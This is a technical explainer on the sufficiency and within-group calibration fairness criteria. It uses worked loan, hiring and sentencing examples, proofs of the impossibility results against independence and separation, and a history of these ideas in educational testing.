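# Sufficiency and calibration within groups as a test of fair decisions

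## What does sufficiency require of a decision?

Sufficiency is a statistical test of fairness between groups. It applies to decisions based on a forecast about a person, such as a bank's decision to lend to people it expects to repay or a college's decision to admit applicants it expects to graduate. Among people who received the same decision, the outcome the institution was trying to forecast must occur equally often in every group. If 90% of the men who got a loan repay it, but only 80% of the women who got one do, the bank's lending decisions fail the test.

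Researchers have proposed dozens of such tests. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning (2023), reduces them to three basic ones: independence, separation and sufficiency. The choice among them became a public dispute in 2016, when journalists and a software company applied different tests to the same risk score used in American courts and reached opposite conclusions.

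### A bank and two groups

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications from each of two groups, a and b. The *outcome*, Y, is what the bank would like to know in advance, with Y = 1 if the applicant repays and Y = 0 if the applicant defaults. Machine-learning texts also call it the label or the target. The *group*, A, is the category across which we compare the bank's conduct, usually a socially salient one such as race or sex. The *decision*, R, is 1 if the bank lends and 0 if it refuses. Many institutions first compute a *score*, a number on a scale, and base the decision on it. We use R for scores too, because the definitions work the same way for both.

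Four counts per group describe everything that matters for the tests.

| | Group a, repays | Group a, defaults | Group b, repays | Group b, defaults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank lends (R = 1) | 720 | 80 | 360 | 40 |
| Bank refuses (R = 0) | 80 | 120 | 240 | 360 |

A real bank could not fill in all of the lower row, because it never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) discusses this gap under the name "selective labels". For the sake of the definitions, we assume the bank does know.

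Six rates follow from the counts by division.

| Rate | What it measures | Group a | Group b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate, π | share of the whole group who repay | 800/1,000 = 80% | 600/1,000 = 60% |
| Selection rate, μ | share of the whole group who get a loan | 800/1,000 = 80% | 400/1,000 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value, p | share of borrowers who repay | 720/800 = 90% | 360/400 = 90% |
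| False omission rate, q | share of refused applicants who would have repaid | 80/200 = 40% | 240/600 = 40% |
| False positive rate | share of defaulters who get a loan | 80/200 = 40% | 40/400 = 10% |
| False negative rate | share of repayers whom the bank refuses | 80/800 = 10% | 240/600 = 40% |

The last two are the error rates. They are easy to confuse with p and q because both pairs are based on the same mistakes, but the denominators differ. In group b, the bank refused 240 creditworthy people, who make up 40% of its refusals (q) and also 40% of the creditworthy applicants (the false negative rate). These two figures are equal only by coincidence. In group a, the creditworthy people the bank refused make up 40% of refusals but only 10% of creditworthy applicants.

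"Positive" means only that the value is 1. In lending, the positive decision and the positive outcome are both welcome, and a false positive is a loan to someone who will default. In a court, the positive decision is often the label "high risk" and the positive outcome is a new arrest, so a false positive harms the person who receives it. Barocas and colleagues call this reversal a frequent source of confusion.

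Four of the rates hang together. Everyone who would repay is either among the borrowers or among the refused, so

π = μp + (1 − μ)q.

The letters and the equation come from *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026). In group a, the equation reads 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and in group b, 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6. When p and q differ, rearranging the equation gives μ = (π − q)/(p − q), so once p and q are fixed, a group's base rate determines what share of its members get loans. With p at 90% and q at 40%, the bank must lend to 80% of a group in which 80% would repay, and to 40% of a group in which 60% would repay.

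### The two neighbouring criteria

In the formulas below, ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the vertical bar | means "given", or "among people with".

Independence holds if every group receives each decision at the same rate:

R ⊥ A, or for a yes-or-no decision P(R = 1 | A = a) = P(R = 1 | A = b).

Separation holds if, among people with the same outcome, every group receives each decision at the same rate, which for a yes-or-no decision makes both error rates equal:

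R ⊥ A | Y, or P(R = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(R = 1 | Y = y, A = b) for y = 0 and y = 1.

Independence is also called demographic parity or statistical parity, and separation is also called equalized odds. The bank fails independence because it lends to 80% of one group and 40% of the other. It also fails separation, because among people who would repay, it refuses 10% of one group and 40% of the other.

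### Sufficiency in full

Sufficiency holds if, given the decision, group membership says nothing more about the outcome:

Y ⊥ A | R.

Written out for an outcome that either occurs or does not, the condition is

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b)

for every decision or score r and every pair of groups. A yes-or-no decision has two values of r and so yields two equations. At r = 1 the equation makes p equal across groups, and at r = 0 it makes q equal. The bank passes, with p at 90% and q at 40% in both groups.

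An auditor who sees the bank's decision but not the applicant's group puts the chance of repayment at 90% if the bank lent and 40% if it refused. Under sufficiency, learning the group changes neither estimate. Barocas and colleagues describe the criterion similarly, saying that the score already contains whatever the group could contribute to predicting the outcome. This holds only when the auditor knows the decision. Without it, knowing the group would help the auditor predict repayment, since 80% of group a repay and 60% of group b.

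Conditional independence is symmetric, so sufficiency also means that among people who received the same decision, knowing a person's outcome doesn't help predict their group. Group a makes up two thirds of the borrowers who repaid (720 of 1,080) and two thirds of those who defaulted (80 of 120). Among the people the bank refused, group a makes up a quarter of those who would have repaid (80 of 320) and a quarter of those who would not have (120 of 480).

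Separation and sufficiency have the same form, with R and Y swapped. Separation compares how the bank treats people who would behave the same way, while sufficiency compares how people behave when the bank has treated them the same way. Mitchell and colleagues associate separation with the point of view of the people being assessed and sufficiency with that of the decision-maker, who has a prediction but doesn't yet know the outcome.

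Sufficiency requires both equations to hold. Suppose the bank changes its practice in group b and lends to 500 people, of whom 450 repay and 50 default. Its borrowers still repay at 90% in both groups. But of the 500 people it now refuses in group b, 150 would have repaid, so q is 30% there against 40% in group a. Sufficiency fails because a refused applicant's chance of repaying now depends on their group, even though the bank's loan book shows equal repayment rates. Because of selective labels, the loan book is usually the only evidence available, which makes q much harder to check than the repayment rate among borrowers.

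All three criteria depend only on A, R and Y, not on what information the bank used or what it intended. With two groups, two decisions and two outcomes, the eight counts in the first table are enough to determine whether each criterion holds.

### Only combinations that occur

Sufficiency constrains a combination of decision and group only if someone falls into it. Suppose the bank scores applicants from 1 to 10 and no one in group b scores 10. The share of group b's tens who repay is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so group a's tens have no rate to match. Sufficiency still requires equal repayment rates at every score that both groups receive.

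The textbook formula covers all groups and all scores without stating this restriction. Benger and Ligett include it in their definition of calibration, which applies only to pairs of score and group with a probability above zero. They also allow for groups that have no scores in common. In that extreme case, each score occurs in only one group, so the rule passes the test without any comparison between groups. This follows from the definition, and more careful wording would not prevent it. If a score occurs in only one group, anyone who knows the score already knows the group, so learning the group adds no information.

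We can compare p between the groups only if the bank lends to at least one person in each, and q only if it refuses at least one person in each. If both conditions hold, sufficiency requires exactly that p be equal across the groups and that q be equal across them. If one of the four combinations of group and decision is empty, sufficiency requires only the equation that doesn't involve that combination.

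The test still applies to a combination with only three people in it, but a repayment rate from three people is very weak evidence. The definitions concern whole populations, so anyone who applies them to a sample also has to account for sampling error.

### Calibration by group

Scores often look like probabilities, and it is natural to want them to behave that way. A score between 0 and 1 is *calibrated* if, for every value r, a fraction r of the people who score r have the outcome:

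P(Y = 1 | R = r) = r.

If a score is calibrated, 70% of all applicants who score 0.7 repay. Barocas and colleagues warn against reading the score as the probability that a particular individual will repay, and they add that calibration need not hold within any subgroup. Suppose 200 applicants score 0.7, 100 from each group, and 80 repay in group a but only 60 in group b. In total, 140 of the 200 repay, or 70%, so the score is calibrated at 0.7 overall. Yet it underestimates group a's repayment rate by ten percentage points and overestimates group b's by ten.

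*Calibration by group* rules this out. It requires the fraction to be right in every group separately:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r

for every group a and every score r that occurs in it. Mitchell and colleagues call the same property calibration within groups, and Benger and Ligett call it group-calibration.

Calibration by group implies sufficiency. If the share of people with score r who have the outcome is r in both group a and group b, then the two groups have equal shares, as sufficiency requires.

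Sufficiency does not strictly imply calibration within groups. The bank's decision satisfies sufficiency, but people with R = 1 repay at a rate of 0.9, not 1, and people with R = 0 repay at a rate of 0.4, not 0. A score from 1 to 10 cannot be calibrated either, because a share of people cannot exceed 1. But the problem seems to be only in the labels. If 0.9 replaces 1 and 0.4 replaces 0, the bank's decision is calibrated in both groups.

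Barocas and colleagues prove that if a score R satisfies sufficiency, there is a function ℓ such that the renamed score ℓ(R) is calibrated by group (Proposition 1).

1. For each value r of the score, let ℓ(r) = P(Y = 1 | R = r), the share of all people at r who have the outcome. By sufficiency this share is the same in every group in which r occurs, so ℓ(r) is also equal to P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) for each such group a.
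2. Replace every score r by ℓ(r). Pick a group a and a new value v, and look at the members of a who now score v. They may have come from several old values r₁, r₂ and so on, each with ℓ(rᵢ) = v.
3. The share of these people who have the outcome is a weighted average of the shares at the old values. The weight wᵢ is the fraction of them who came from rᵢ. By step 1 every share in the average is v, so P(Y = 1 | ℓ(R) = v, A = a) = w₁v + w₂v + … = v.

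The weights in step 3 may differ between groups without affecting the result, because an average of equal numbers is the same under any weights. The function ℓ is the same for everyone, so whoever does the renaming doesn't need to know anyone's group.

Step 2 shows that "renaming" can involve some merging. For example, a lender might grade applicants as poor, fair, good and excellent, with repayment rates of 40%, 70%, 70% and 90% respectively in both groups. The new scores are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, so fair and good become one class. This merging preserves sufficiency because the two classes had the same repayment rate. A cutoff merges classes with different rates, which does not in general preserve sufficiency.

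Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, describe calibration by group as ordinary calibration combined with a lack of dependence on the group, which is sufficiency. The decomposition is exact. If a score is calibrated and sufficient, then P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r) = r, where the first step uses sufficiency and the second calibration. For questions of fairness between groups, calibration therefore adds a convention for expressing the score. The convention helps a loan officer, who can read a calibrated score without a conversion table, though someone still needs outcome data to build the table that calibrates the score.

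### Different names for the same conditions

Two of the most common terms in this field have two meanings each. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), an influential paper on scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, calls a score well-calibrated if, at each of its values, the same share of defendants of each race reoffend. That share need not equal the score. Chouldechova's "calibration" is therefore the textbook's sufficiency, which is weaker than calibration by group in the sense above.

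The papers also use letters differently. Chouldechova writes S for the score and R for the defendant's race, while the textbook uses R for the decision or score. The letter p is the base rate in Chouldechova's notation but the positive predictive value in Benger and Ligett's. A reader who carries a formula from one paper to another without checking the letters will get a wrong result, which may still look plausible.

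The second ambiguous term is "predictive parity". For Chouldechova it means only that the positive predictive value is equal across groups at a given cutoff. Baer and colleagues credit the term to Chouldechova but define it for both values of a yes-or-no prediction, so that it covers q as well as p. Benger and Ligett do the same and note in a footnote that other authors mean p alone. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) uses the narrow meaning and lists two other names for the wide one: "overall predictive parity", from Mayson, and "conditional use accuracy equality", from Berk and colleagues. Both names cover the negative predictive value, the share of people with a negative decision for whom the outcome does not occur. This is 1 − q, so it is equal across groups exactly when q is.

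| Term | Who uses it so | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficiency | Barocas and colleagues; Baer and colleagues; Benger and Ligett | outcome equally common across groups at each decision or score |
| Calibration | Chouldechova | the same as sufficiency, for a score |
| Calibration | Barocas and colleagues; Benger and Ligett | a fraction r of all people at score r have the outcome, groups pooled |
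| Calibration by group, calibration within groups, group-calibration | Barocas and colleagues; Mitchell and colleagues; Benger and Ligett | a fraction r at score r in every group |
| Predictive parity | Chouldechova; *Fairness Metrics* | equal p |
| Predictive parity | Baer and colleagues; Benger and Ligett | equal p and equal q |

At the bank that lent to 500 people in group b, borrowers repay at a rate of 90% in both groups, but refused applicants would repay at 40% in one group and 30% in the other. The bank therefore satisfies predictive parity as Chouldechova defines it but violates it as Benger and Ligett define it. Chouldechova's narrower meaning is older and more useful to keep, because "sufficiency" already names the wider one.

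### Origins in educational testing

The mathematics is about fifty years older than the machine-learning papers. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces it to the United States after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, when critics began to ask whether colleges and employers were using tests that discriminated in ways the new law forbade.

T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, gave the first formal answer. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, called a test biased for members of a subgroup if its predictions for them are consistently too high or consistently too low. The study fitted straight lines to predict college grades from Scholastic Aptitude Test scores for black and white students at three integrated colleges. If the groups share one line, the test is unbiased. At two colleges in the east, Cleary found no significant difference between the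 lines. At the third, in the southwest, the lines differed, and the test predicted higher grades for black students than they went on to earn, so by Cleary's definition it was slightly biased in their favour. A journal version, Cleary (1968), in *Test Bias*, brought the definition to a wider audience.

Cleary's condition and sufficiency share the idea that once the score is known, the group should not help to predict the outcome. Two of the standard accounts disagree about whether sufficiency implies Cleary's condition. Barocas and colleagues write that it does. Hutchinson and Mitchell hold that the two are equivalent when scores and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution, but that in general sufficiency does not guarantee Cleary's straight-line condition.

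A small example supports Hutchinson and Mitchell. Suppose a test has three possible scores, 1, 2 and 3, and the graduation rates at those scores are 10%, 20% and 60% in both groups. The score satisfies sufficiency. Suppose also that group a has 90 students at score 1, 20 at score 2 and 90 at score 3, while group b has 10, 180 and 10. The best-fitting straight line through all 400 students predicts graduation rates of 2.5%, 27.5% and 52.5% at the three scores, and 27.5% for each group as a whole. The actual rates are 33.5% in group a and 21.5% in group b. The line is consistently too low for group a and too high for group b only because a straight line cannot follow the bend in the true rates.

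In 1971 Richard Darlington restated Cleary's condition, along with three competitors, in terms of correlations. Write ρ with two subscripts for the correlation between two variables. Cleary's condition becomes

ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y) / ρ(R,Y),

and this amounts to saying that group and outcome have no correlation left once one subtracts the straight-line influence of the score. A second criterion, ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y) × ρ(R,Y), is the counterpart of separation, and a third, ρ(A,R) = 0, the counterpart of independence. The fourth, ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y), stands for a proposal by Robert Thorndike that each group should have as many people selected, relative to the other, as it has people who would succeed.

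The four criteria can require very different correlations between test and group. If group and outcome correlate at 0.2, the value Darlington used in a graph of the criteria, and test and outcome correlate at 0.5, then a fair test correlates with the group at 0.4 under Cleary's condition, 0.2 under Thorndike's, 0.1 under the counterpart of separation, and zero under that of independence. As the test's correlation with the outcome falls, the correlation with the group required by Cleary's condition rises, while that required by the counterpart of separation falls. If the test's correlation with the outcome is below 0.2, Cleary's condition would require a correlation with the group greater than 1, which is impossible, so no such test can be fair in this sense. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that Darlington's formulas match sufficiency, separation and independence exactly only for normally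 distributed variables. A group variable with two values is never normally distributed, so the formulas are closely related to the modern criteria but not equivalent to them.

Hillel Einhorn and Alan Bass, also in 1971, shifted the question from the test to its use, and later writers have often misreported their proposal. Barocas and colleagues credit them with equality of p, as did Mary Lewis in a 1978 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But according to *Bias in Selection*, a contemporary account by Nancy Cole, Einhorn and Bass had the employer fix the lowest chance of success it would accept in a new hire, say 70%, and then set each group's cutoff at the score where the chance of success is exactly that. This makes the chance of success at the cutoff equal across groups, but p, the average chance among everyone hired, can still differ. If the hires from one group score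 well above the cutoff and average an 85% chance of success, while those from the other score just above it and average 75%, the employer has followed Einhorn and Bass's rule and has unequal positive predictive values. Hutchinson and Mitchell read the proposal as Cole does, and this reading is more trustworthy because Cole works from Einhorn and Bass's own equation for the cutoff. If the score itself is sufficient, a single cutoff for everyone meets Einhorn and Bass's condition, because the same score carries the same chance of success in each group.

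Robert Linn defined equality of p on its own in 1973. Three years later Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick paired it with equality of the negative predictive value, and the two together are sufficiency for a yes-or-no decision. Their article also defined a second pair, equal error rates, which is now called separation. One entry in Hutchinson and Mitchell's list of equivalents mislabels this second pair "sufficiency", but their comparison table has it right. Linn, Petersen and Novick were mapping the possibilities and did not recommend the criteria they defined. Petersen and Novick thought both pairs would hold only in unusual circumstances, though Hutchinson and Mitchell consider their argument flawed. The search for a formula nearly stopped after 1976. In 2001 Cole judged that some thirty years of research had produced no analysis that could settle whether a test was fair.

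## Why does giving everyone the same decision fail the test?

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, a and b, whose base rates of repayment are 50% and 30%, and lends to everyone. The bank treats no applicant worse than another, but 500 of the 1,000 borrowers in group a repay, compared with 300 of the 1,000 in group b. The positive predictive value p is therefore 50% in group a and 30% in group b, so the bank's decisions fail sufficiency.

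This happens with any *constant decision*, meaning a rule that gives every person the same R. If everyone in group a gets a loan, then the borrowers in group a are simply group a, and

P(Y = 1 | R = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | A = a) = πₐ.

When everyone gets the same decision, R never varies, so conditioning on it changes nothing. The sufficiency equation reduces to πₐ = π_b, so a constant decision passes if the base rates are equal and otherwise fails by the difference between them. A bank that refuses everyone fails by the same 20 points, but the gap is in q.

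Since a constant decision leaves either p or q undefined, sufficiency requires only that the other be equal across groups. Benger and Ligett define predictive parity only for rules that give both decisions, so a constant decision neither satisfies nor violates their definition. It does, however, violate sufficiency.

An auditor who knows only that an applicant got a loan would estimate a 40% chance of repayment, the average for all 2,000 applicants, because everyone got a loan. Learning the applicant's group changes the estimate to 50% or 30%.

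A constant score has the same problem. If the bank gives everyone a score of 0.4, the score is calibrated for the applicants as a whole, because 800 of the 2,000 repay, but it is not calibrated within either group.

### A lottery

Decisions that differ between applicants can also fail the test. Suppose the bank draws lots and gives each applicant a 40% chance of a loan. On average, the results are as follows.

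| | Group a | Group b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Borrowers who repay | 200 | 120 |
| Borrowers who default | 200 | 280 |
| Refused applicants who would repay | 300 | 180 |
| Refused applicants who would default | 300 | 420 |
| Positive predictive value, p | 200/400 = 50% | 120/400 = 30% |
| False omission rate, q | 300/600 = 50% | 180/600 = 30% |

The bank now makes two different decisions, and sufficiency fails for both, because a random sample of either group repays at that group's base rate, whether it consists of the winners or the losers. Giving the groups different odds would not help. If the bank lent to a random 70% of group a and a random 20% of group b, p and q would both still be 50% in group a and 30% in group b.

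The argument doesn't need a literal lottery. It needs only that, within each group, the decision carries no information about the outcome:

Y ⊥ R | A.

Sufficiency can fail even when people receive different decisions. Suppose the decision is independent of the outcome within each group. Then P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) equals the group's base rate, πₐ, for every decision r that occurs in group a, and likewise for group b. If the base rates differ, sufficiency fails at every decision that members of both groups receive. This happens when a bank lends by drawing lots, or lends to applicants with even file numbers, provided that file numbers have nothing to do with repayment. A bank that assigns scores from 1 to 10 at random fails at all ten scores.

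Adding chance to a rule that passes can also break it. The bank with base rates of 80% and 60% passed the test with p at 90% and q at 40%. Suppose it now picks half the applicants in each group at random and decides their cases by lottery, with the same selection rate the group had before. For a mixture of this kind, Benger and Ligett derive

new p = ηp + (1 − η)π and new q = ηq + (1 − η)π,

where η is the share of cases the bank still decides in the old way. With η at one half, p falls to 85% in group a and 75% in group b, while q rises to 60% and 50%. Both gaps are 10 points, which is the share of cases left to chance times the 20-point difference in base rates.

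### The other two criteria

Lending to everyone fails sufficiency but satisfies independence and separation. The bank selects 100% of both groups, and its error rates are equal because it lends to every repayer and every defaulter in each group. The lottery with 40% odds also satisfies both criteria. It selects 40% of each group, lends to 40% of the defaulters in each group and refuses 60% of the repayers in each. A lottery with different odds for the two groups fails all three criteria.

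Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give an example in which the uninformative rule looks like an ordinary classifier. A bank has 8,000 mortgage applications and too few staff to examine them all, so an algorithm preselects the promising ones. Of the 6,000 applicants with long careers, 2,000 are good, meaning they would repay on time, as are 200 of the 2,000 young applicants. At what the paper calls Operation Point A, the algorithm preselects 600 good and 1,200 bad applicants from the older group, and 60 good and 540 bad applicants from the younger group. It thus selects 30% of each group overall, and 30% of both the good and the bad applicants within it. Bargh and colleagues write that one can see this point as fair by these three measures.

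Sufficiency fails badly here. Among the preselected, 33% of the older applicants and 10% of the younger ones would repay on time. These are the groups' base rates, and the figures are the same among those the algorithm turned down. The algorithm also doesn't help the bank. Of the 2,400 files it passes on, 660 (27.5%) are good, the same share as in the original pile. The staff could have expected the same result from picking 30% of the files in each group at random.

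### Independence and sufficiency exclude each other

The constant decision and the equal-odds lottery both satisfy independence, so they fail sufficiency when base rates differ between groups. Proposition 2 of *Classification* states that no decision or score can satisfy both criteria if group and outcome are not independent, which for a yes-or-no outcome means that base rates differ.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the proof takes three steps.

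1. A group's base rate is the average, over all decisions, of the share of people at each decision who have the outcome: πₐ = Σᵣ P(R = r | A = a) × P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a).
2. Under independence, the first factor is the same in both groups. Under sufficiency, the second factor is the same.
3. The two sums are then equal term by term, so πₐ = π_b.

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, a paper on the limits of checklists of fairness criteria, argue in essentially this way. The textbook uses a rule of probability called contraction, which also covers outcomes with more than two values. If R is independent of A, and Y is independent of A given R, then

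P(Y, R | A) = P(R | A) × P(Y | R, A) = P(R) × P(Y | R) = P(Y, R).

So A is independent of the pair (Y, R), and therefore of Y alone.

Sufficiency doesn't constrain a decision that only one group receives. This exception doesn't affect the proposition, because independence requires both groups to receive each decision at the same rate, which means no decision can go to only one group.

The proof requires full sufficiency, because even a useful rule can have both equal positive predictive values and equal selection rates. Suppose the base rates of repayment are 50% in group a and 30% in group b. A bank could lend to 20% of each group and have 90% of the borrowers repay in both. But among those refused, 40% in group a and 15% in group b would have repaid, so sufficiency fails. Mitchell and colleagues overlook this possibility when they apply the impossibility results to risk scores in court.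 They write that equal positive or negative predictive values can coexist with equal decision rates only if the groups have equal re-arrest rates or the model is useless. The lending rule is a counterexample, since it is useful and the base rates differ. A useless model could not meet both conditions when base rates differ.

Proposition 2 matters in practice because independence is often the only criterion an institution can check, since it requires no data on outcomes. Bargh and colleagues report that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights asks for a comparison equivalent to independence when an agency uses profiling to choose people for closer investigation. If the true rate of violations differs between groups, an agency that selects the same share of each group cannot satisfy sufficiency. Either the share of investigations that find a violation or the share of violations among the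 people it left alone will differ between the groups.

### Independence and separation allow only uninformative decisions

The lottery satisfies both independence and separation even when base rates differ. If the outcome has two values, only rules like the lottery can do this (Proposition 3 in the textbook).

Let t be the share of repayers who get a loan and f the share of defaulters who do. Under separation, t and f are the same in both groups. Everyone who gets a loan is either a repayer or a defaulter, so the selection rates are

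μₐ = πₐt + (1 − πₐ)f and μ_b = π_bt + (1 − π_b)f,

and subtracting one from the other gives

μₐ − μ_b = (πₐ − π_b)(t − f).

Independence makes the left side zero. If the base rates differ, t must equal f, so in each group the bank is as likely to lend to a defaulter as to a repayer. The decision then carries no information about the outcome. For a score with many values, the same argument applies to the share of people at each value.

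Bargh and colleagues prove this equation as their Theorem 1 and add that the common value of t and f is also the selection rate in each group. Two more versions of their mortgage example use an informative algorithm. At Operation Point B, it selects 70% of the good applicants and 30% of the bad ones in each group, so separation holds, but the selection rates are 43% for older applicants and 34% for younger ones. At Operation Point C, it still selects 70% of the good applicants in each group, but both selection rates are 30%. Keeping the rates equal means selecting 10% of the bad applicants in the older group and about 26% in the younger one, so separation fails.

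Matsui Smola and Smola use an identity of the same form to prove the result for scores. Their identity replaces selection rates with the whole distribution of scores, and t − f with the difference between the score distributions of people with and without the outcome. They call this difference the predictive signal. When the base rates differ, independence and separation together imply that this signal is zero.

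When base rates differ, the rules that satisfy both independence and separation are exactly the uninformative ones that give each decision at the same rate in both groups, and all of them fail sufficiency. Whether a lottery can still be fair is a separate, moral question.

The textbook notes that Proposition 3 fails for outcomes with more than two values. Suppose loan applicants would either repay on time, repay late or default. In each group, the bank lends to 80% of those who would repay on time, 50% of those who would repay late and 20% of those who would default. These three types make up 30%, 40% and 30% of group a, and 10%, 80% and 10% of group b. The bank lends to half of each group, so independence and separation both hold, although its decisions are informative and the groups differ. Proposition 2 still applies. Sufficiency fails because 48% of those who get loans in group a repay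 on time, compared with 16% in group b.

### Sufficiency through an underlying score

Giving everyone the same decision passes under one definition in the literature. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study how to infer a person's priorities from the decisions they make under uncertainty. Their example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. To minimise expected cost, the doctor treats everyone whose chance of a heart attack is at least c, where c reflects how bad an unnecessary treatment is compared with a missed heart attack. Using a different c for insured and uninsured patients looks like discrimination.

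Laidlaw and Russell connect this idea to the fairness literature by defining sufficiency for a decision rule in terms of an underlying score. A rule satisfies their definition if there is a function r of the available information that is sufficient (Y ⊥ A | r), and a cutoff such that the rule gives the positive decision exactly when r reaches it.

The bank that lends to everyone passes because its decision is a cutoff on a sufficient score, even though its borrowers repay at different rates in the two groups. Suppose its information sorts applicants into two classes, whose members have a 70% and a 20% chance of repaying, whichever group they belong to. Group a has 600 applicants in the better class and 400 in the worse one, while group b has 200 and 800, so the base rates are 50% and 30%. A score of 0.7 or 0.2 is calibrated within each group, so it is sufficient, and a cutoff of 0.1 gives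 everyone a loan.

Laidlaw and Russell have a reason to look at the standard behind the decision, because two groups can face the same standard at the cutoff and still have different values of p, as with Einhorn and Bass's rule for hiring. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. Someone who wants to know whether the doctor applies one standard to both groups may not want to count that difference as unfair.

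As written, however, the definition excludes no rule that follows from the available information. Suppose the bank lends to everyone in group a but only to the better class in group b, so that members of the worse class get a loan only if they belong to group a. Let r be the applicant's chance of repaying, plus 2 if the bank lends to them. The borrowers in group a score 2.7 or 2.2, the borrowers in group b score 2.7, and the refused applicants in group b score 0.2. A cutoff of 1.5 reproduces the bank's decisions. The only score that occurs in both groups is 2.7, where 70% repay in each, so r is sufficient and the bank passes the test. The same construction works for any such rule, because the applicant's chance of repaying can always be worked out from r, and once that is known, knowing the group doesn't improve the prediction.

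This contradicts half of the lemma that Laidlaw and Russell draw from their definition. They correctly show that a decision-maker who uses the same c for every group satisfies the definition. They also claim that one who uses different values fails it if some people's chances lie between those values. But the bank just described passes, even though its cutoff is lower for group a than for group b and 1,200 applicants fall in between. To prove this claim, they argue that people with the positive decision have the outcome at different rates in the two groups, and conclude that the underlying score is not sufficient. But the bank that lends to everyone has unequal rates among its borrowers, and the score behind its decisions is sufficient.

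The definition needs a fixed score, and the natural choice is the chance of the outcome given everything the decision-maker knows. With that score, the definition becomes what Mitchell and colleagues call single-threshold fairness, which they list separately from sufficiency. The bank that lends to everyone still passes, since it applies the same cutoff to both groups. The bank that turns away only the worse class of group b now fails. A lottery also fails, because no cutoff reproduces its results.

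The choice of definition also determines what an auditor needs to know. To check for a single cutoff, the auditor must know each applicant's chance of repaying, given the bank's information, in addition to the groups, decisions and outcomes. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the relationship between information and outcomes is known, but acknowledge that it rarely is in practice.

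## How many different decisions are needed, and must there be one for each outcome?

A lottery fails sufficiency because its results carry no information about the outcome. At the opposite extreme, suppose a judge knows exactly what every defendant would do if released. In group a, 60% would commit no new offence, 30% a minor one and 10% a violent one. In group b, the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The judge releases those who would commit no offence, orders supervision for those who would commit a minor one, and detains those who would commit a violent one.

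These decisions satisfy sufficiency. Everyone in detention would have committed a violent offence, whichever group they belong to, and the other two decisions match their labels in the same way. Whatever the base rates, if each label has its own decision and everyone gets the right one, then P(Y = y | R = r, A = a) is 1 when r is the decision for label y and 0 otherwise, in every group. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, call sufficiency a "conservative" criterion because a classifier that makes no errors always satisfies it. The judge also satisfies separation, because people with the same label all get the same decision, but not independence, because 10% of group a and 30% of group b go to detention.

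Perfect foresight appears in the literature mostly as an exception to impossibility theorems. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves one such theorem, whose only two exceptions are perfect prediction and equal base rates. Mitchell and colleagues say one could call both exceptions "trivial, degenerate, or even utopian". Perfect foresight is still a useful starting point here, because a judge who has it can fail the test only by having too few decisions or by using them in the wrong way.

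### When two labels share a decision

Suppose the law allows only release and detention, and the judge detains everyone who would commit any offence. In group a, that is 40% of defendants, a quarter of whom would commit a violent offence. In group b, it is 60% of defendants, half of whom would. Sufficiency fails at detention because the share of detainees who would commit a violent offence differs between the groups, even though the judge was not wrong about anyone.

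The other ways of merging labels fail too.

| Labels that share a decision | Share compared | Group a | Group b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor and violent | violent | 10/40 = 25% | 30/60 = 50% |
| None and minor | minor | 30/90 = 33% | 30/70 = 43% |
| None and violent | violent | 10/70 = 14% | 30/70 = 43% |
| All three | violent | 10/100 = 10% | 30/100 = 30% |

If two labels with base rates π₁ and π₂ share a decision, the first label makes up π₁/(π₁ + π₂) of the people who receive that decision. This fraction is the same in every group only if the ratio of π₁ to π₂ is. For example, a group with 20% violent offenders and 60% minor offenders has three minor offenders for every violent one, just like group a. If a judge detains both kinds, 25% of the detainees in each group are violent offenders. Sufficiency therefore holds, although the judge detains 40% of group a and 80% of the other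 group. The constant decision merges all the labels, so it satisfies sufficiency only if each label has the same base rate in every group.

The merged rule in this last example also satisfies separation, although the decision to detain doesn't reveal who would be violent. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ, only a perfect score can satisfy both criteria, but their theorem covers only yes-or-no outcomes. With three labels, an imperfect decision can satisfy both. Grazioso and colleagues prove a version for any number of labels, but it also requires that at least one decision be given to some people with each label. Here neither release nor detention covers all three labels, so their result doesn't apply.

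### The labels an auditor chooses

The judge who detains every future offender fails the test only if the auditor distinguishes minor from violent offences. An auditor who records only whether each person would reoffend finds a rate of 100% among the detainees in both groups and 0% among the people released, so the judge passes.

If the decisions stay the same, merging labels in the audit can hide a failure but never create one. When the shares of minor and violent offenders at each decision are both equal across groups, their sum is equal too, but the sum can also be equal when the separate shares are not. Splitting a label can therefore turn a pass into a failure. If the auditor divided violent offences into assault and robbery, even the judge with three decisions would fail unless the ratio of assault to robbery was the same in both groups.

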